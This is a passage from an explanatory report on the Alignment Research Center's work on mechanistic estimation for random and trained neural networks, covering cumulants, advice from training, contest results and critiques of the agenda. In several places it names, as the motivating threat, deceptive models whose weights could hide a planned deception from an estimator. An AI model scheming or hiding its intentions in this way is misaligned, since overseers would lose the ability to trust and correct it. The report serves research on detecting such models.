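*AlgZoo* uses almost nothing from the theory of random networks. ARC looked for exact regions, symmetries and the functions of individual neurons, and did not use cumulants. The 432-weight network would be poorly suited to them. Reading ten numbers is like passing through ten layers of width 16, so the ratio of depth to width is about 0.6. The ratio was 1/8 in the first phase of ARC's contest, and cumulant methods did worse than sampling even there. If the conjectured error for random MLPs is even a rough guide,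 each additional order of cumulants would do little to improve the estimate at a ratio of 0.6, whatever the weights were.

The network's repeated weights also break the independence between layers, even before training. A failure of cumulant propagation on the 432-weight network could therefore be due to narrowness, repeated weights or training. To isolate the effect of training, one would have to compare trained and untrained MLPs of the same large width on Gaussian inputs.

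One trained network covered by the proofs has a fairly wide hidden layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer with 512 MLP neurons that computes the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. The transformer represents each number as an angle at each of a few frequencies. To score a possible answer c, its MLP has to turn an angle proportional to (a + b)/2 into one proportional to a + b.

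Yip and colleagues explained this step by imagining an infinitely wide layer. Each neuron responds to the angle with its own offset φ, called its phase, and has a phase of almost exactly 2φ in its output weights. For one frequency k, with infinitely many neurons and evenly spread phases, the sum over neurons becomes an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

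where φ runs over a full circle. The result is largest when c is the correct answer. A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron.

For the network they studied most closely, the actual error of this approximation was 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. The bound they could prove without trying every input was 48% to 70%. Both figures describe error in the MLP's output, not the network's accuracy. The bound is loose because errors in neighboring rectangles partly cancel, which the proof cannot take into account. In 100 of 151 networks trained from different seeds, the neurons' input and output frequencies all matched, as the explanation requires.

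Width simplifies both this trained network and a random one, but in different ways. In a random network, the contributions of many neurons add up to something close to a Gaussian. In this trained network, they add up to a particular function, because each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase. If the two phases were independent, the integral would average to zero and the network could not do addition this way. An estimator that assumed independent layers would therefore miss the calculation entirely, but one given the phase relation as advice could replace the sum over hundreds of neurons with a short formula.

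## Updating the estimate as the network trains

In the network that adds numbers, people found the relation between the neurons' phases and wrote it down. ARC wants an algorithm that collects such facts automatically as a network trains and passes them to an estimator as advice. After each gradient step, the algorithm would revise the advice to fit the new weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* offers ideas for this inductive step but no working method.

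Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as the sum of a structured part and a random part, where the structured part is what training selected because it lowers the loss. They take the idea from the mathematician Terence Tao, who used a similar division to study patterns in the prime numbers. The advice would describe the structured part, and the methods for random networks would handle the random part.

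### One direction and a random remainder

The quadratic neuron from earlier, Y = (z² − 1)/√2, shows how much a single piece of advice can help. Treating Y as Gaussian gave 0.399 for the average of ReLU(Y), while the true average is 0.342. Suppose the advice names the direction v for which z = v·x. The inputs are Gaussian, so z is a standard normal variable, and the estimator can work out the neuron's output for each value of z and then average over z:

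E[ReLU(Y)] = ∫ ReLU((z² − 1)/√2) · p(z) dz = 0.342

where p is the standard normal density. Adding up the integrand at 101 evenly spaced values of z from −5 to 5 already gives the average to within 0.0006. Sampling would take about 2 million runs to do as well, whereas it needed only about 210 to beat the Gaussian estimate.

Most neurons also receive input that doesn't depend on z. In the earlier layer of width 10,000 with a rank-one change, one next-layer neuron received 0.56z² plus a remainder with variance 0.68. For a fixed z, 0.56z² is a constant, and the remainder is close to Gaussian because it is a sum of many small terms. Averaging over z then gives a mean output of 0.75 for that neuron. Covariance propagation without advice gives 0.69, because it misses about half of the variance. Assuming the whole input is Gaussian, with the correct variance, gives 0.79. The advice that fixes both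 errors is a list of 10,000 numbers, for a matrix with 100 million weights.

Cui and colleagues analyzed this situation, in which the hidden features after one large training step were equivalent to Gaussian ones once z was held fixed. Longer training is harder to handle because the calculation repeats the propagation for every value of z. With ten important directions and only five values for each, the propagation would have to run almost 10 million times. ARC also limits the length of the advice, so it cannot grow by one direction per step, and most updates would have to revise or merge what is already there.

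The random part may also cause problems, because later layers can come to depend on the particular random numbers in earlier layers, as they did in the experiment with frozen layers.

### A trained second layer on a random first layer

ARC has made the most progress on the network mentioned earlier that has a random first layer and a trained second layer. It has n₀ inputs, one very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons and a single output. The final pre-activation is

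f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of hidden neuron i and vᵢ is its outgoing weight. One more activation function turns f(x) into the output.

Low-order cumulants are not enough here because, as ARC's *Competing with sampling* points out, the largest cumulants can be of high order. ARC's alternative describes f as a polynomial in the inputs. It writes each neuron's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials and collects all the coefficients of degree d in a table with d indices, known as a tensor. (ARC's researchers had run out of Roman and Greek letters, so they named these tensors after the Hebrew letter shin.) If every wᵢ has length 1, the tensor of degree d is

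T_d = (c_d / d!) · Σᵢ vᵢ · (wᵢ ⊗ … ⊗ wᵢ)

where c_d is a coefficient of the activation function and the product contains d copies of wᵢ. T₁ is a list of n₀ numbers, T₂ is an n₀ × n₀ matrix, and T₃ has n₀³ entries. With random second-layer weights, the terms of each sum have random signs and mostly cancel. Training can choose v so that they add up at any degree.

The estimator receives these tensors as advice. ARC calculates that the ones the estimator needs will fit if 1/ε², the number of samples it has to match, is less than n₁. This condition is demanding because hidden layers in practice are usually only a few times as wide as their input. With 100 inputs, for example, T₃ has a million entries. If the estimator needs every tensor with up to 1/ε² entries, as a similar ARC algorithm does, then matching a million samples requires tensors up to degree 3 and a hidden layer of more than a million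 neurons.

Updating the tensors during training is simple in principle because T_d is linear in v. When gradient descent changes v, the same formula gives the change in T_d, with the change in v substituted for v. Evaluating that formula from scratch at every step would be slow, since for T₃ and 100 inputs it takes about 10,000 times as many operations as running the network once. ARC believes that an explaining algorithm can learn the tensors alongside gradient descent. If training also changed the first layer, the tensors would no longer depend linearly on the weights, so this shortcut would not work.

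### Adding up the tensor contractions

The estimator still has to get from the tensors to the average output. It does this through the cumulants of f, which are sums of contractions. A contraction multiplies entries from several copies of the tensors and adds up the results over the indices they share. If f has only a degree-2 part, with a symmetric matrix A, every contraction is a ring of copies of A, and for r ≥ 2 the cumulants are

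κᵣ = 2ʳ⁻¹ · (r − 1)! · tr(Aʳ)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the neuron Y, the matrix has a single nonzero entry of 1/√2, provided that the first coordinate points along v. The formula gives 1, 2.83 and 12 for the second, third and fourth cumulants, as before. If A spreads the same variance evenly over 10,000 directions, the third cumulant drops to 0.028.

The drop occurs because the largest singular value of the spread-out matrix is only 0.007, compared with 0.71 for the matrix of Y. ARC hopes to use this to reduce computation. A contraction can matter only if every tensor in it has a large operator norm, which plays the role of the largest singular value. The algorithm could therefore abandon a contraction as soon as it produces a tensor with a small norm.

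Tensors of degree 3 and above can be connected in infinitely many patterns, and even one pattern can be slow to evaluate. For example, if four copies of T₃ each share one index with each of the others, there are six shared indices, so with 100 inputs, summing over every combination directly means adding 10¹² terms. When the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the time allowed for matching sampling is long enough to approximate the whole sum by brute force. When the hidden layer is large but not enormous, the algorithm needs a faster method, which ARC was still looking for in 2025.

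Stopping the sum early is also risky, because including the fourth cumulant made the estimate for Y worse. ARC is unsure whether a finished algorithm would be useful in practice. It would probably be complicated and therefore slow, but it would be designed for the worst possible v and might do much better on typical ones.

ARC has not announced a full solution since, and in 2026 Wu and colleagues still listed learned MLPs as an open challenge. The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge concerns random MLPs. Its second phase changed the shape of the networks but did not add trained ones, and it closed to entries on October 17, 2026, according to AIcrowd.

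### Half-spaces with one special direction

A simpler problem shows how far ARC's methods extend beyond uniformly random weights. Given k vectors in n dimensions, the problem is to estimate the probability that a random direction x has a nonnegative dot product with all of them. Each vector defines a half-space, the set of points on its side of a flat boundary through the origin, so this probability is the fraction of the sphere that lies in all k half-spaces. It is also the probability that all k neurons in a ReLU layer are active at once. The probability is ¼ for two perpendicular vectors and around 1/2ᵏ for k random vectors. The estimator has to find how much the probability for a particular set of vectors differs from 1/2ᵏ.

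ARC's algorithm starts with the constant function 1. For each half-space in turn, it multiplies its current polynomial by a function that is 1 inside the half-space and 0 outside, then replaces the product with the closest polynomial of degree d. After the last half-space, it returns the polynomial's exact average. The degree is the largest d for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², so competing with 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions takes polynomials of degree 2.

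ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains why this simplification loses so little. The factors still to come are random, but their distribution is known, so the algorithm can keep the parts of the polynomial that those factors are most likely to affect. The same approach estimates how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula. In most of the problems that ARC tried, it roughly matched or beat sampling, apart from logarithmic factors. It did less well on the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones. (A permanent is like a determinant without the minus signs.)

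All of these solutions need a lot of symmetry. When the k vectors are uniformly random, no direction is special. ARC believes that, apart from some details, it has also solved the case in which the vectors come from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance aI + bμμᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and a and b are numbers. In this case only the direction μ is special, much as one direction is in a layer's weights after a single gradient step. ARC has no general solution for an arbitrary covariance matrix. It also hasn't solved the case in which a learning algorithm chooses the vectors, and it does not know whether an estimator would need advice there or whether the problem is simple enough to solve without it.

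Another method, by Winer, allows a different kind of structure. It applies to products of certain functions on bit strings, where each function is a sum of a few simple patterns with positive or negative coefficients. The coefficients can be any size, as long as their signs are random. This fits the earlier finding that training harms the estimates most when it aligns signs, a case this method leaves unsolved.

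### Weights as a typical draw from another distribution

ARC's other idea is to build the structured part into the distribution of the weights instead of adding it as a separate term. The advice would specify a new distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. For a layer after one gradient step, this could be a Gaussian with extra variance along v. An estimator that works on average over the new distribution should then work for the trained weights too. The distribution would have to cover all the layers jointly, because the error in the rank-one example came from a match between one layer's changes and the next layer's weights.

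Winer connects this idea to two measures from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million random bits have a complexity of about a million, although they have no structure to explain. Sophistication is the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. For random bits, the set is all strings of that length, so the sophistication is close to zero. Advice would contain only the structure that sophistication measures, and the methods for random networks would handle the rest.

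Short programs can take too long to run. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely describe its weights, but recovering them from that description means repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, ranging from short and slow to longer and faster.

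*Competing with sampling* proposes using compression directly. ARC would first find an estimator that works without advice on every program that cannot be compressed efficiently. If a program can be compressed efficiently, the advice would be its compressed version, and the estimator would analyze that instead. The estimator would have to work for a kind of network that can run any program, which is one reason ARC is interested in random recurrent networks. The compressed version must also expand in time proportional to the size of the original. ARC is unsure whether an algorithm could find this version as fast as training finds the weights.

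ARC itself writes that it does not think this plan works quite as stated, because of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a network begins by applying such a function to its own weights and uses the result in all its later computation. A training algorithm could try about a million random settings of the weights and keep one for which the first 20 bits of the result are zero. Those zeros might determine the network's behavior, yet the weights would look random and have no shorter description from which they could be computed quickly. The advice would have to describe the function's result instead of the weights.

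### Why ARC wants to watch training

Both ideas leave open whether the algorithm needs information from training or can use just the finished weights. In the rank-one example, the finished weights are enough. The change has a singular value of 20, while the random part's singular values reach only about 2.8, so a standard matrix calculation finds the direction v. ARC's researchers also explained their smallest *AlgZoo* models from the finished weights.

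ARC insists on watching the network train because of program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand the code. Most cryptographers believe that a strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. Winer describes it as hiding everything about the original algorithm except its inputs and outputs from any observer with a realistic amount of time. The formal guarantee is somewhat weaker: given two programs of the same size that behave identically, no such observer can tell which of them was obfuscated. A neural network is a program, so in the worst case its weights could hide its structure in this way.

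Obfuscation does not affect sampling. If an obfuscated program outputs 1 on 80% of inputs, a hundred runs give a good estimate. A mechanistic estimator is not allowed to assume that other inputs behave like those hundred, and it cannot find a reason for the 80% in the code. It would therefore do worse than sampling unless it were given the reason, which someone who watched the program being written could supply. This is why Wu and colleagues limit their broad conjecture to cases where the estimator has access to the training trajectory or to whatever process selected the weights.

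ARC plans to add each piece of structure to the advice as training adds it to the weights. If a model learns a useful rule of thumb for Go, for example, the advice should gain the same rule. The argument shows that the finished weights alone are not enough in the worst case. Ordinary training may not be close to the worst case, since gradient descent is not designed to hide structure. But ARC wants guarantees for models that might be deceptive, and the worst case is hard to rule out for those models.

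This requirement creates a practical problem if a company stops training models from scratch and only refines a base model from an earlier year, because ARC could not have watched the original training. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raises this case in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critical series he wrote after leaving. He understood ARC's position to be that this could be fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

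### Whether every surprise has a reason

The whole approach depends on a belief that ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, after a phrase of the mathematician Timothy Gowers. According to this principle, if a result is far from what a sensible heuristic estimate predicts, there must be a structural reason that can be stated briefly in the right language. For a neural network, this means that whenever the average output is many standard deviations from the random-network estimate, there is an explanation that could serve as advice.

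The favorite example comes from number theory. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and treating the two members of each pair as independent gives an estimate of around 6,200 pairs below a million. The actual count is 8,169. The estimate is too low because if a number is odd, so is the number two above it, and similar links exist for divisibility by 3, 5 and every other prime. Correcting for all these links gives about 8,250.

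Matolcsi finds the principle plausible for mathematics but still doubts it. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* names the Hadamard conjecture as the most worrying possible counterexample. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. According to the conjecture, one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple heuristic reason for it and found none. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found, which Matolcsi calls an awkward foundation for a plan to align AI.

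Such cases are hard to judge partly because "simple explanation" has no formal definition. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, work with a version that someone could prove or refute. It uses random reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits, with no two strings going to the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so the expected number that do is 2ⁿ. The probability that none do is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), which is below 1 in 10 trillion when n = 5.

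ARC conjectures that a fast program exists for checking a proposed explanation of a circuit. Whenever the coincidence occurs, some explanation must pass the check, but for 99% of random circuits, every explanation must fail. The checker is allowed to be wrong about the other 1% because the coincidence is much rarer than that. If the conjecture holds, circuits with the rare behavior have structure that a short explanation can identify. Dunbar and Aaronson write that if it fails, inscrutable circuits may be common, and AI models probably contain some.

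They want to move the test from circuits to neural networks, which requires random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Otherwise it is hard to say what would count as a coincidence. Using an expansion that neglects small effects of finite width, they show that deep, wide random networks have this property exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over standard normal inputs. ReLU's average is not zero. Over random weights, two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one ReLU layer and 0.49 after two, and the correlation keeps rising toward 1 with more layers. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes its average zero and gives the network the required property. For such networks, they propose counting it as a coincidence if no input in a chosen set produces an output whose entries are all negative.

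Proving the conjecture would still leave ARC far from its goal. The conjecture covers random circuits that happen to have a strange property, whereas training systematically produces properties that would be improbable by chance. It also requires only that an explanation exist and be quick to check, but for trained networks an algorithm has to find the explanation.

### Whether anyone can find the reason

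ARC has long regarded finding explanations as the weakest point of its plan. Its early post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called this the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there was no simple, intuitive reason to expect it to be feasible. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano draws an argument for optimism from the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. If gradient descent can find the far more complex patterns in a neural network, perhaps a similar search can also find their explanations.

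The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because mathematicians sometimes take decades to explain a pattern they noticed quickly, whereas ARC needs explanations in about the time training takes.

Matolcsi's main criticism is that the search could focus on the wrong explanations. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might then put all its effort into rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, and miss the part of the network that plans a deception. A commenter replied that gradient descent already makes such choices in determining what a model learns, so a search run in parallel with it could make the same ones. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because gradient descent only has to learn what improves performance, while the search must reliably explain scheming even when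 doing so brings no improvement.

In 2026 an ARC researcher replied under the same post that the plan no longer requires this choice. When Matolcsi wrote, ARC expected to accept some facts about computation without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system. The advice would cover all the structure that training added and leave the endless unstructured detail to the estimator, which becomes more accurate the longer it runs. The researcher conceded that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. The change also makes failure easier to recognize, because ARC can no longer excuse a bad estimate of a chess program by saying that the missing fact has no explanation.

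A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* saw little evidence that ARC's direction is the foundation of a universal theory, and would rather see work that improves and tests the assumptions people make when they analyze a model statistically. Matolcsi puts the probability that ARC's ambitious plan works at roughly zero, whereas ARC's researchers usually gave 10–20%. Matolcsi says a single method that explains several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks would change this view.

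ARC has no such method yet. Winer describes this part of the agenda as having "a lot of half-baked thoughts" and attributes this to the lack of even one non-trivial case that ARC fully understands. There is no catalog of the kinds of structure that training can produce, no settled way to write them down, and no complete account of how an estimator should use them. In an August 2026 reply to a comment on *Returning to ARC*, ARC said it could not yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard and that explaining the *AlgZoo* models would be a huge milestone. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

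## Are random networks a useful first step?

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced its 2026 contest, it called starting with random networks a bet that researchers can first build good estimators for these networks and then learn to adapt them at each step of training. In the comments, a contestant wrote that a contest on trained MLPs would be much more motivating, and a reader asked what the bet was based on. ARC answered that it relies mainly on examples where the matching sampling principle appears to hold, a lack of compelling counterexamples, and philosophical reasoning. Starting with random networks was a judgment call about what is plausible, tractable and informative.

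Another ARC researcher agreed in the same thread that trained models are the real goal, and gave a longer argument. Some of its premises are stronger than others.

### Every network starts random

Training from scratch begins with random weights, so an estimator that follows training has to be accurate for them. It then needs a reliable way to update its estimates as the weights change, much as a proof by induction needs a reliable step from each case to the next. The trained weights don't have to resemble the initial ones for this to work, which matters because some trained matrices in the Pythia language models are nearly unrelated to their initial values.

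The number of training steps is a bigger concern. Pythia models train for 143,000 steps. If every update of the estimate added an error in the same direction, each error could be at most 1/143,000 of the total error ARC can tolerate. If the errors were independent, each could be about 1/378 of the total. An estimator that recalculates its answer from the current weights would avoid much of this, because only mistakes in the advice would carry over from one step to the next.

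The base case, a result for random networks, is also incomplete. Language models start as random transformers, with attention, normalization and connections that skip layers, whereas the 2026 theorem covers wide MLPs of fixed depth. Without a result for random transformers, the induction cannot start for any current language model. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center named narrow MLPs, convolutional networks and transformers, all with random weights, as possible next projects. The center's Winer writes that the team still learns important lessons from each new architecture, and would like to hand some architectures to academics who know them well.

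### The disorder persists after training

In the thread, the ARC researcher mainly argued that a trained network has all the messiness of a random one, along with much richer structure. If so, understanding trained networks would require a theory of that messiness, whatever else training adds.

Measurements of singular values only partly support using random networks as a first step. Much of a trained weight matrix often looks random, but in some language models training produced most of the random-looking part, so that part may depend on the data and on other layers. An estimator for random networks requires independence between layers, which random-looking singular values don't guarantee.

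A commenter raised a similar doubt. They distinguished Gaussian from non-Gaussian kinds of random-looking mess, and did not expect the errors in trained models to look Gaussian. They expected the non-Gaussian kind to be more common and to have more structure, which an adversary could exploit but an estimator could also use. They asked whether ARC thought it was acceptable to model the errors as Gaussian with some higher-order cumulants anyway.

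Random networks are not exactly Gaussian either, and the small departures matter. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo describes a cumulant estimator entered in the second phase of the contest. Setting the skewness of the last layer's pre-activations to zero made the estimator's mean squared error ten times larger. So ARC only needs trained networks' departures from Gaussian to be few enough to track, or regular enough to describe in the advice. The worked examples of trained neurons show that a fixed number of cumulants won't always be enough, so the advice will sometimes have to describe what the cumulants miss.

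### An explanation cannot skip the disorder

The same ARC researcher said that interpretability research often explains part of a behavior, then reaches a point where "a bunch of messy and complicated stuff happens." The reader can't tell whether the explanation covers the important part of the behavior or leaves it out. The researcher made an exception for networks trained so long that they converge to a very simple algorithm.

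The 432-weight model is good evidence for this premise, because a clean description of what it does leaves out the imperfections that determine its error rate. But handling imperfections doesn't always require a theory of them. Suppose an explanation predicts the network's output on each input, the predictions account for 99% of the variance, and researchers can calculate their average exactly. The researchers would then need to run the network on sampled inputs only to estimate the average difference between the predictions and the actual outputs. That difference has a hundredth of the outputs' variance, so 100 runs would give as accurate an estimate as 10,000 runs without the explanation.

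ARC's rule excludes this method because the method assumes that the remainder on untried inputs resembles the remainder on tried ones. That assumption is safe for an ordinary average such as accuracy, so the reason for excluding the method is weak there. The reason is much stronger for a catastrophe that happens on one input in a billion, because the samples would almost certainly miss it. The case for studying disorder therefore depends on ARC's interest in rare events.

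Combining an estimate with sampling has worked poorly on some random networks. At width 1,024 and depth 16, 504aldo calculated that sampling would have to become between 33 and 300 times less noisy to be worth adding to the cumulant estimate, and the best realistic improvement was a factor of 1.5. No quantity that took little compute to calculate was correlated with the estimate's error. Combining the two might work better on trained networks, because they have regularities that an explanation can predict.

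### Structure can be added one step at a time

This premise has the least evidence. ARC has not finished even the case where training changes only the second layer, and nobody has demonstrated an estimator that keeps working as a deep network is trained from random weights to a useful level of performance.

One argument for starting with random networks is that each gradient step changes the weights only a little, so the correct average output usually changes only a little too. But even a small change can be hard to calculate. Training can align many tiny changes in one layer with the weights of the next, and an estimator has to account for that alignment even if no single weight looks unusual.

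The improvements that make estimators work well on random networks may also make them harder to apply to trained ones. To avoid calculating most of the fourth-order cumulants, 504aldo found a formula that makes them proportional to the covariances, with one constant per layer. They fitted the 16 constants to eight random networks, and the formula roughly halved the mean squared error with almost no extra computation. The estimator also compresses the non-Gaussian contributions from earlier layers, which works because multiplying by further weight matrices concentrates them in fewer directions. Training could change both the constants and how much compression is safe, and the estimator would then need new values as the weights changed.

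The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use mechanistic estimates to train networks as well as to check them. Training would start from a random network, where the estimate of the loss is known to be good, and use gradient descent to lower that estimate. ARC expects the resulting models to generalize differently, because mechanistic estimates make different kinds of errors than sampling does. A random starting point is useful, but it does not ensure that the estimate stays accurate during training. Gradient descent would lower the estimate partly by moving the weights to where the estimate is too low.

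### Failure would show early that the project should stop

ARC's researcher wrote in the thread that current algorithms for random networks are not good enough. The researcher thinks that adequate ones probably exist, and that nobody has found them because so little research has addressed the question directly. If they don't exist, ARC wants to find out soon and give up on the project.

Starting with random networks makes sense, because an approach that has to work on every network must work on random ones. How much anyone learns from success depends on how likely failure was. Suppose someone gives ARC's whole plan a 10% chance of working and its first step, handling random networks, a 90% chance. Success on random networks then raises the chance for the whole plan only to 11%. If they had given the first step a 50% chance, success would raise it to 20%. Wide, shallow random networks were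 the easier case. Narrow ones, and ones whose depth grows with their width, are a more informative test because success is less certain.

An early warning also requires agreement on what counts as failure. Hilton and colleagues spent about six months trying to show that mechanistic estimators can always do slightly better than sampling. An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean, a computer proof checker. They consider this only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle. That is reasonable, because the principle makes a weaker claim, which the counterexample doesn't contradict. They had also found estimators that do better than sampling on several problems, including random logical formulas and random tensors. Still, ARC has not said publicly what result on random networks would make it stop.

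They called the work a strategic mistake for a different reason. It took about a person-year, on a formal problem that AI systems predictably had a good chance of solving soon. AI systems can also improve estimators for random networks, because a program can score each attempt. 504aldo directed the work, but the language model Claude wrote all the code. This reduces the time researchers need to spend on random networks. It also strengthens the case for spending that time on training, where nobody has yet stated the problem as precisely.

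### How the contest depended on width and depth

The contest tested only random networks, but it is useful for judging transfer because the best methods changed when the organizers changed only the shape of the networks.

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Depth ÷ width | Leading approach among known methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Third-order cumulants with learned corrections |
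| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Sampling with carefully arranged inputs |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Third-order cumulants plus part of the fourth order |

The organizers changed the network's shape for Phase 2 because, AIcrowd wrote, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The compute budget allowed about as many ordinary runs of the network in Phase 2 as in Phase 1.

In Phase 2, 504aldo's entry scored about 200 times better than plain sampling, while covariance propagation, which ARC supplied as a baseline, scored only about three times better. The score multiplies the mean squared error by the fraction of the budget used, so it allows for differences in computation. However, the rules counted every entry as using at least a tenth of the budget, and the baseline used only about 2%. Adding third-order cumulants to covariance propagation cut its mean squared error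 by a factor of about 88.

jamesrahenry measured where a basic analytic method stops beating sampling, using networks of five widths and seven depths. The method had as much computation as a number of runs equal to twice the width. At depth 12 it won at every width from 64 to 1,024. The depth at which sampling caught up was below 24 for width 64, about 32 for width 256, and at least 48 for width 1,024.

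A researcher who sees cumulant propagation fail on a trained network should therefore first check it on a random network of the same shape. Some large models have a favorable shape. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 blocks and a hidden width of 4,096, so its depth-to-width ratio is 1/128, or 1/64 if the attention and feed-forward parts count as separate layers. But it is a transformer, and the contest provides no evidence about how errors grow in transformers.

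The standings are provisional because, according to AIcrowd, the prize ranking depends on running each team's chosen entry on new random networks. A participant wrote on the forum that the winners were due on November 15, 2026, but no final ranking for either phase appears to be public. The published methods are also a selected sample. jamesrahenry cites a contestant who reviewed 1,405 graded Phase 1 entries and found that 864 scored better than their own, nearly all without any description. In Phase 2, 504aldo, who was about tenth in September, did not know what methods the top entries used.

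### Methods that use the symmetry of the contest

The best-documented sampling methods in Phase 1 relied on two properties of the contest that real models lack. The first hidden layer received independent Gaussian inputs, which favor no direction, and the neurons had no biases (constants added to a neuron's weighted sum before the nonlinearity).

Without biases, doubling the input of a ReLU network doubles its output. Its average output over Gaussian inputs is then its average output over inputs of length 1 in all directions, multiplied by the average length of a Gaussian input, which is about 16 in 256 dimensions. A contestant could calculate that average length exactly and use every run to cover the directions evenly. With biases, doubling the input may not double the output. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1) outputs 1 when x is 2 but 3 when x is 4.

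Several teams independently built the same set of 66,048 directions, made up of 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, together with their opposites. Any two directions from different groups have a dot product of 1/16 or −1/16, which spreads the groups as evenly as possible. In one team's comparison, using this set gave about a third of the error of using independent random inputs. According to jamesrahenry, another contestant proved that no fixed set of the same size with nonnegative weights could do better by more than about 0.02%.

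The proof concerns the annealed average over random weights in an infinitely wide network. Training makes some input directions matter far more than others, so the guarantee no longer applies. Rotating the whole set at random would still give an unbiased estimate for any trained ReLU network without biases, but it might not beat ordinary sampling.

Pairing each input x with its opposite, −x, is the technique that most clearly depends on artificial inputs. The pairing cancels part of the error, but it requires x and −x to be equally likely. One contestant found that removing the opposites made the product of error and compute 119 times larger. Text and photographs don't have this symmetry. The negative of a photograph, for example, isn't usually a photograph the network might receive.

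Teams also saved computation by skipping neurons that never switched on in trial runs. This method suits deep random ReLU networks. In a very wide one, two perpendicular inputs produce pre-activations with a correlation of about 0.97 by layer 32, so more than half of the neurons in that layer stay on or stay off for nearly every input. Designers of practical networks use normalization and connections that skip layers partly to keep signals from becoming this similar. Skipping neurons that switch on only occasionally can add error, which matters for rare events. One contestant found that skipping those active in fewer than 16 of 1,024 trial runs doubled the mean squared error.

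Cumulant propagation depends less on these symmetries. It can handle a bias by adding a constant to a neuron's mean, and it can start from a Gaussian that varies more in some directions than others. But it depends on wide layers with independent weights. Sampling methods assume less about the weights, so they may be more robust to training, while cumulant methods may be more robust to a change of input distribution.

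The contest score does not distinguish between these kinds of progress. Hilton and colleagues note that carefully arranged samples often beat random ones, even though the method is not mechanistic. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore added separate prizes for algorithmic ideas. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say the judges are less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or performance optimization. Those prizes may be better evidence than the score ranking of which ideas could transfer to trained networks.

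### Could a contest use trained networks?

ARC's reply to the contestant who wanted trained networks was the worry, described earlier, that entrants could win with a formula fitted in advance.

In Phase 1, the contestant keenanpepper trained a predictor on about 499,000 random networks. It carried summary statistics from layer to layer and, according to jamesrahenry, scored about three times worse than plain sampling. This result doesn't refute ARC's concern, because the average output of a random network depends on the fine detail of its weights, while networks trained on one task may all behave so similarly that a crude formula predicts them well.

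In the thread, a commenter who had trained a transformer to extract memorized strings from MLPs agreed that offline learning could win such a contest. Their model was faster than sampling but slower than a gradient-based search for inputs. They thought learned predictors would fail if the contest required high numerical precision. The organizers could also keep the training task secret until entries closed, to stop contestants from fitting a formula to it. Neither measure would guarantee a mechanistic winner, but Phase 1 did not either.

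### Other places to start

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) disagree about how long to keep working on Gaussian networks. In 2025, ARC thought that solving random recurrent networks might be major progress toward the general problem, because such networks can run any program. In a later comment, an ARC researcher who played a major role in the MLP work saw a drawback in recurrent networks, which is that their activations are still jointly Gaussian when the networks are wide. Trained networks lack this property, so ARC will eventually have to work without it, and the researcher wanted to do so as soon as possible to reduce the risk. The two claims about recurrent networks are compatible, because the Gaussian result holds for a fixed number of steps as the width grows, and a narrow network that runs for many steps can behave quite differently.

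The researcher mentioned three alternatives under discussion at ARC: narrow MLPs, random Boolean circuits, and wide MLPs trained so that they learn features.

In narrow random MLPs, the Gaussian approximation no longer holds, but the layers are still independent. Testing an estimator on them would show whether it works when a few neurons dominate each sum. They are also a missing base case for the *AlgZoo* models, most of which are too narrow for the existing theory even before training. Solving them would still leave the problem of alignment between layers.

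Random Boolean circuits are even further from Gaussian, since every value is 0 or 1. Structure can arise in them by chance, for example when two parts of a circuit share an input. These circuits are directly relevant to ARC's conjecture that every striking coincidence has an explanation. But gradient descent cannot train an ordinary Boolean circuit, so they offer no natural test of how an estimator would follow training.

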